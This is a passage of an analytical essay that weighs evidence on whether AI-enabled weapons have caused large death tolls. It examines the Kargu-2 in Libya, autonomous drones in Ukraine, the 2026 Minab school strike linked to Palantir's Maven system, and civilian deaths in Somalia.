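The panel also did not report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The next paragraph of its report uses the phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, which the drones were helping to destroy. Vincent's article applied the phrase to Haftar's forces. McDonald doubted that anyone could attribute casualties to one weapon, because howitzers and rocket launchers were also firing during the offensive.

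The rest of the report adds little. The annex on the Kargu-2 is a one-page infographic headed "loitering munition", a term the panel also uses in its list of embargo violations. The panel was documenting an illegal arms transfer by Turkey, so it had no particular need to establish who or what had selected each target.

Turkish officials and the manufacturer disputed the claim that Kargu-2 drones had attacked autonomously in Libya. Military sources told Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) that the drones had flown autonomously to target areas there on multiple occasions, but that operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. The manufacturer, STM, also denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The headline goes further than the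 denial by referring to capability. STM's own description of the drone includes an autonomous mode, so the dispute is about whether anyone used it.

Independent experts disagreed about how much to infer from the panel's report. Kallenborn told The New York Times that the panel "heavily implies, but does not state" that the drone selected a target autonomously and harmed someone. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations replied that the report doesn't establish how independently the drone acted, and that loitering munitions with some autonomy were not new. Kallenborn also pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same in autonomous mode as under manual control, so witnesses could not have told which mode it was in.

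The panel's later evidence has not settled the question either. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2022) mentions two sets of corrections to the earlier report, but its summary does not mention the Kargu-2 again. The Libyan case is therefore a possible autonomous attack with no confirmed deaths and no toll to compare with the threshold of 100.

### How terminal guidance works in Ukraine

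Ukraine has much more evidence, but most of it concerns a different technology. Pilots fly first-person-view (FPV) drones by watching live video, and a jammer that drowns out the radio signal can throw the drone off course. Terminal guidance solves this by moving the last part of the flight on board:

1. The drone flies toward the target area. On longer flights, where jamming also disrupts satellite navigation, software can work out its position by comparing roads, rivers and landscape contours in the camera image with stored satellite pictures, as Euromaidan Press (2026) explains.
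2. The pilot picks an object in the video. In some systems, according to StrategyPage's *AI Drones At War In Ukraine* (2026), the software proposes targets and the operator confirms one.
3. The onboard computer locks onto that object and follows it from frame to frame, correcting the drone's course as either of them moves.
4. Jamming cuts the link. The drone continues because it no longer needs the pilot's commands, and it covers the last several hundred metres alone.

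Operators of software that searches an area set a zone and perhaps a type of target, such as trucks. The software scans the camera image, classifies what appears and attacks something that matches. Both this kind of drone and one with terminal guidance may hit a truck with no radio link and no person watching, but with terminal guidance a person chose that truck. A drone with terminal guidance may lose its target and hit something beside it, whereas a searching drone may classify a civilian van as a military truck.

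Accounts of the same drone can differ on whether it acts under human command or autonomously. The Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone, attacked "operator-defined targets" in the Shield AI test. Trench Art (2026) describes Hornets in Ukraine that "autonomously hunt" for Russian supply trucks up to 100 miles behind the front. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* notes that the AI's precise role is very difficult to know. CSIS finds that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own.

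### How many drones, and how much the AI adds

Ukraine's forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Only some of these had AI. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale AI targeting to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. The clearest figure for AI use is for the Hornet loitering munition. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), a defence source said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting.

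Evidence on accuracy is thinner. Data cited by United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, suggest that AI-assisted targeting can make inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. At that upper limit, if "effective" refers to the number of hits, three of every four hits would depend on the AI. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot named Mex said his team "simply could not hit" an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*, another pilot called the AI his unit had tested "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving vehicles.

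Mex's strike would pass a counterfactual test, and there have probably been many like it. More than half of 10,000 Hornet strikes is at least 5,000, and if one in 50 of those killed one person, they would have killed 100 people in three months. A rule that adds up deaths across strikes and includes soldiers has therefore very likely been met in Ukraine, even though people chose most of the targets.

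No single strike comes close to killing 100 people. StrategyPage puts the Hornet's payload at 5 kilograms, enough to destroy a truck. Such a drone could kill that many only in unusual circumstances, for example by setting off an ammunition store beside a barracks.

### Reported attacks without human target choice

Two reported attacks fit the narrower rule better. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, described a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. According to Small Wars Journal, ten drones in what he called "Terminator mode" cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked without human input. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice of the original New Scientist report, describes the drones as "set to destroy anything in a given area". They reportedly killed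 Russian soldiers, but neither account gives a death toll.

The account comes from a single industry source. Ukraine has not confirmed it and has a reason not to, because it officially bans drones from targeting people autonomously in the final stage of an attack. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, reports that officials were discussing a looser rule with defence companies. The Lowdown Blog (2026), reposting a press report, says the drone maker SkyFall is among the companies quietly testing software in Ukraine that can single out people.

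The case with the best physical evidence is a Russian drone strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone hit a wall near a petrol station, and its wreckage killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had directed the drone to a specific location and that software had selected the final target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises their findings, drawing on a New York Times investigation.

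Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage. Its object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). Walla's *שליחות AI קטלנית* (2026) reports that the developers had trained it to recognise gas tanks and to navigate using images of the terrain. These findings come from one side in the war, and code shows what a drone could do more clearly than what it did on a particular flight. They are still far stronger than the evidence from Libya, where the panel had no comparable record of the software.

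Even here, the AI's contribution to the deaths is uncertain. The operators chose the location, and the developers chose the kind of object to attack. The drone then missed, so a piloted drone sent to the same petrol station might have killed at least as many people. The attack fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, but it does not clearly pass the counterfactual test.

Counting soldiers changes little under the narrower rule. The attack in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians, and the ten drones in the test near Chasiv Yar are very unlikely to have killed close to 100 soldiers. The true toll from autonomous weapons may be higher, because an autonomous attack can look like a piloted one, and investigators could document the Zaporizhzhia case only because they recovered readable code. An attack that killed 100 people would be hard to hide, but the software's role in it would be much easier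 to hide or mistake.

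## The Minab school strike: did AI cause the deaths?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 100 people, all the identified victims were civilians, and the US military was using an AI-enabled targeting system. This is the hardest case to classify, because the reasons people give for excluding Gaza, Libya and Ukraine don't apply. The dispute is almost entirely about what the targeting system contributed to the strike.

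### How many people died

A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission attributed the attack to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. Airwars (2026) also reports at least 157 people killed, including at least 123 children, none older than 13, and has a name for every person it counts.

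Higher figures come mostly from early reports. Iranian state media put the toll at 168, but in April the county prosecutor lowered it to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a fetus. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman had said about 40% of the bodies could not at first be identified, which may explain the early overcount. Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 deaths, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180. All of these figures exceed the 100-death threshold, as does the number of pupils alone.

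### What Maven does, and where Claude fits

The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system made by the American software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with AI. Google withdrew from the programme in 2018 after its employees protested. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main parts of the system: computer vision, which detects objects in images and video, and a single display that combines data from drones, satellites, radar and text. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the system can suggest targets, help staff rank them and compare the fuel and munitions each attack would need. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said they used it in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

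Computer vision may mistake a civilian truck for a military one. The planning software may instead take a correctly located building with an outdated label, rank it and pair it with a missile. Albergotti's sources said the military used AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets and took fixed sites from lists that staff had built up over decades. The error at Minab therefore looks like a planning failure, though no published evidence shows exactly how the software handled the site.

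Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, is one component of Maven, according to Defense One (2026). Albergotti reports that Claude scans and summarises documents. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026). Claude may therefore have increased the pace of the whole campaign, but no published account shows that it summarised the file on the school or recommended the site. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role. The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists Claude among the allegedly implicated systems.

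### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that satellite images show a wall between the school and the base from 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016. The school also had an online presence for years, according to Just Security.

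American records of the site were out of date. The main target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this account from a Los Angeles Times investigation.

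Reports differ on the entry's description of the building. Bloomberg's sources said it listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility, while people who spoke to the Washington Post said the military had categorised it as a factory, possibly confusing it with a nearby arms depot, according to Newser. In both accounts, the staff planning the strike were using a record that did not identify the building as a school.

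Commanders may have had a more direct warning. *US strike on Iranian school came after 'bypassed warnings'*, published by Pearls and Irritations, cites a July CNN report that senior officers had received messages saying intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". If so, the risk of outdated data was known before the attack, even if nobody had connected it to this building.

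Maven then recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review who spoke to Bloomberg and whose account EconoTimes summarises. They said that some staff at US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, trusted the recommendations too much. Work on a proposed target list took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars.

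Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site. Their work includes checking that targets are really military and helping to list places not to strike, such as schools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by 90%, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. An American official told Bowman and Brumfiel (2026) that Central Command had one person left doing this work. It is unclear whether anyone requested target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target.

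### Human error, stale data or trust in software

Within days, people suspected AI, and Claude in particular. Albergotti reported in March that humans were to blame, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They said analysts missed changes in satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information and even an internet search could have revealed the school.

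Later reporting supports the first part of Albergotti's account, as it also found an outdated database and missed chances to correct it. But much of the account describes how the military usually chooses targets. Albergotti writes that the site "would have been" a target selected in advance and that human reviewers "would have" checked it in the last day or two, which doesn't establish what happened to this file. The claim that AI would have caught the error is weaker still, because an AI-enabled system was in use and reportedly recommended the site.

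In a Guardian essay that spring, the technology historian Kevin Baker also rejected the focus on Claude, but without clearing the software of blame. According to Briefly's summary, *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, Baker identified the targeting system as Maven and attributed the school's classification as a military facility to outdated intelligence. This is compatible with Albergotti's account of the data error, but he and Baker differ on how much responsibility remains with a system built to turn such data into strikes quickly.

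Bloomberg's September account gives AI a larger role than Albergotti does, listing overreliance on Maven among the causes, but it did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates AI's role. The article lists flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts alongside overreliance on AI.

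Palantir defends the technology in general terms. A spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). In a March letter, Palantir (2026) wrote that it had started building principles of international humanitarian law into its defence platform years earlier. Those principles would have helped at Minab only if the platform made users confirm that a site's record was current, or at least warned them about its age.

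David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. That was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. He is probably right, and Bloomberg's sources also described a human decision process. But people could still have relied too heavily on Maven.

The inquiry's report might settle some of this. Egypt Independent reported that, according to members of Congress, a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held onto it since. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covers a July demand for its release. The Pentagon had not published it by 23 October, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. The best evidence that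 Maven recommended the site therefore comes from unnamed people describing an unpublished review.

### Would the deaths have happened without Maven?

The counterfactual test needs a specific alternative, since "without the AI" could mean several things. Three alternatives give different answers.

Without Maven, the missiles might well have hit the school anyway. The error was in the old target records before the software used them, and officers could have taken the same coordinates from the database by hand. Missiles also struck the neighbouring base at around the same time, so planners had a reason to attack that area whatever software they used.

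But the number of deaths also depended on when the missiles arrived. Airwars found that staff had begun closing the school because of the war, and many parents told reporters that the strike came within 30 minutes of the first notice. A strike the next day would probably have hit an almost empty building. According to TechYes (2026), an official told Manson that Maven had taken the military from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, even before language models. If planners had picked 100 sites at random from a list of 1,000 for the first day, the school would have had a 10% chance of being among them.

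Planners prioritize targets, so the base may have been near the top of any list, and the military could have prepared its opening targets months in advance. Nobody has published where the school's site ranked or when planners added it to the first day's plan, so we can only guess whether removing Maven would have prevented the strike or delayed it long enough to save the children.

A slower, proper check of the same target list could have found the school. Its walls and entrances were visible in current images, and it appeared in public listings. Manson argues that the speed of targeting is eroding people's ability to cross-check, which fits what Bloomberg's sources said about misplaced confidence. Albergotti's sources said experts would have removed the site from the list if they had known it was a school.

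More careful review would probably have prevented the attack, but the evidence does not show that a slower pace alone would have led to better checking. Analysts had years before the war to correct the entry and didn't. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to compare the record with a recent image, search online or call in the civilian-harm staff. A reviewer who saw only the old file would have had little reason to doubt the target, however long they took.

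**Maven with current data.** This prediction is the best supported of the three. If the database had identified the building as a school, Maven would have been less likely to recommend it, and a reviewer who saw the entry would have had a clear reason to reject the target. Connecting the analyst's 2019 note to the database might have been enough to prevent the strike. The prediction could be wrong if the system ignored the new label or if commanders were willing to attack a school, but no available evidence suggests either.

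Stale data was therefore very likely a necessary cause of the deaths, but that doesn't rule out Maven as another, because an event can have several necessary causes. The third alternative shows only that bad data mattered. Whether the deaths would also have been avoided without Maven depends on the first two alternatives, and the key facts about those are missing. A contribution standard requires only that Maven recommended the site and staff relied on the recommendation.

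### What happened in Somalia after Maven arrived

One case can't show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less likely in general. Airwars and The Intercept tried to answer that with older American strikes in Somalia. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven's computer vision reportedly reached a base used by American special forces there. Airwars had been recording alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, from which the last row below follows:

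| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. Critics of AI targeting would expect both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike to rise.

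However, the comparison cannot isolate Maven's effect. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and the administration loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could increase both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

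The timing also counts against a simple AI explanation. Amnesty International counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. The sharpest rise came in 2017, almost all of it presumably before Maven arrived in December. The study had no comparison group that operated under the same loosened rules without Maven, and the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used the software. The number of civilian casualties is also disputed. In early 2020, US Africa Command accepted only two from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, The Intercept (2020) reported.

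Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is sound, but the headline suggests more than the data support. Even if all strikes in the Somalia campaign after December 2017 counted as one event, it would not clearly reach the 100-death threshold. The minimum death toll for those two years is 79, and nobody knows how many of those deaths involved AI.

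### The case that AI would make targeting safer

The best argument for AI targeting is that it could catch errors people already make. Analysts missed the school in Minab, though it was visible from space and easy to find online. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare every proposed target with a public service such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

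Such a check is plausible, and a military could use it without letting software choose targets, but its success would depend on what the software looked for. The blogger msukhareva reports an informal test in which Claude picked out the Minab school as a primary target from satellite imagery. One person's test is weak evidence about Maven, but it does show that a model can be given an image of the school and fail to identify it as a school.

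Published accuracy figures for Maven are also poor, though they are old. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Current models may be much better. Even perfect object recognition would not have been enough to prevent the Minab strike, because the military hit the building it meant to hit but was wrong about what it was.

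More sensitive detection can also lead to attacks on people who would otherwise have gone unnoticed. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the people who acted on the detection misidentified the men inside.

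A lower error rate would not necessarily mean fewer deaths. If Maven lets a military strike 1,000 targets a day instead of 100, the error rate must fall by 90% to keep the daily number of mistakes the same. A faster campaign might still cause less harm overall if it ended the war sooner or if the extra targets carried less risk to civilians. Supporters of AI targeting would need to show one of those effects or a very large gain in accuracy, and the published evidence on Maven shows none of these.
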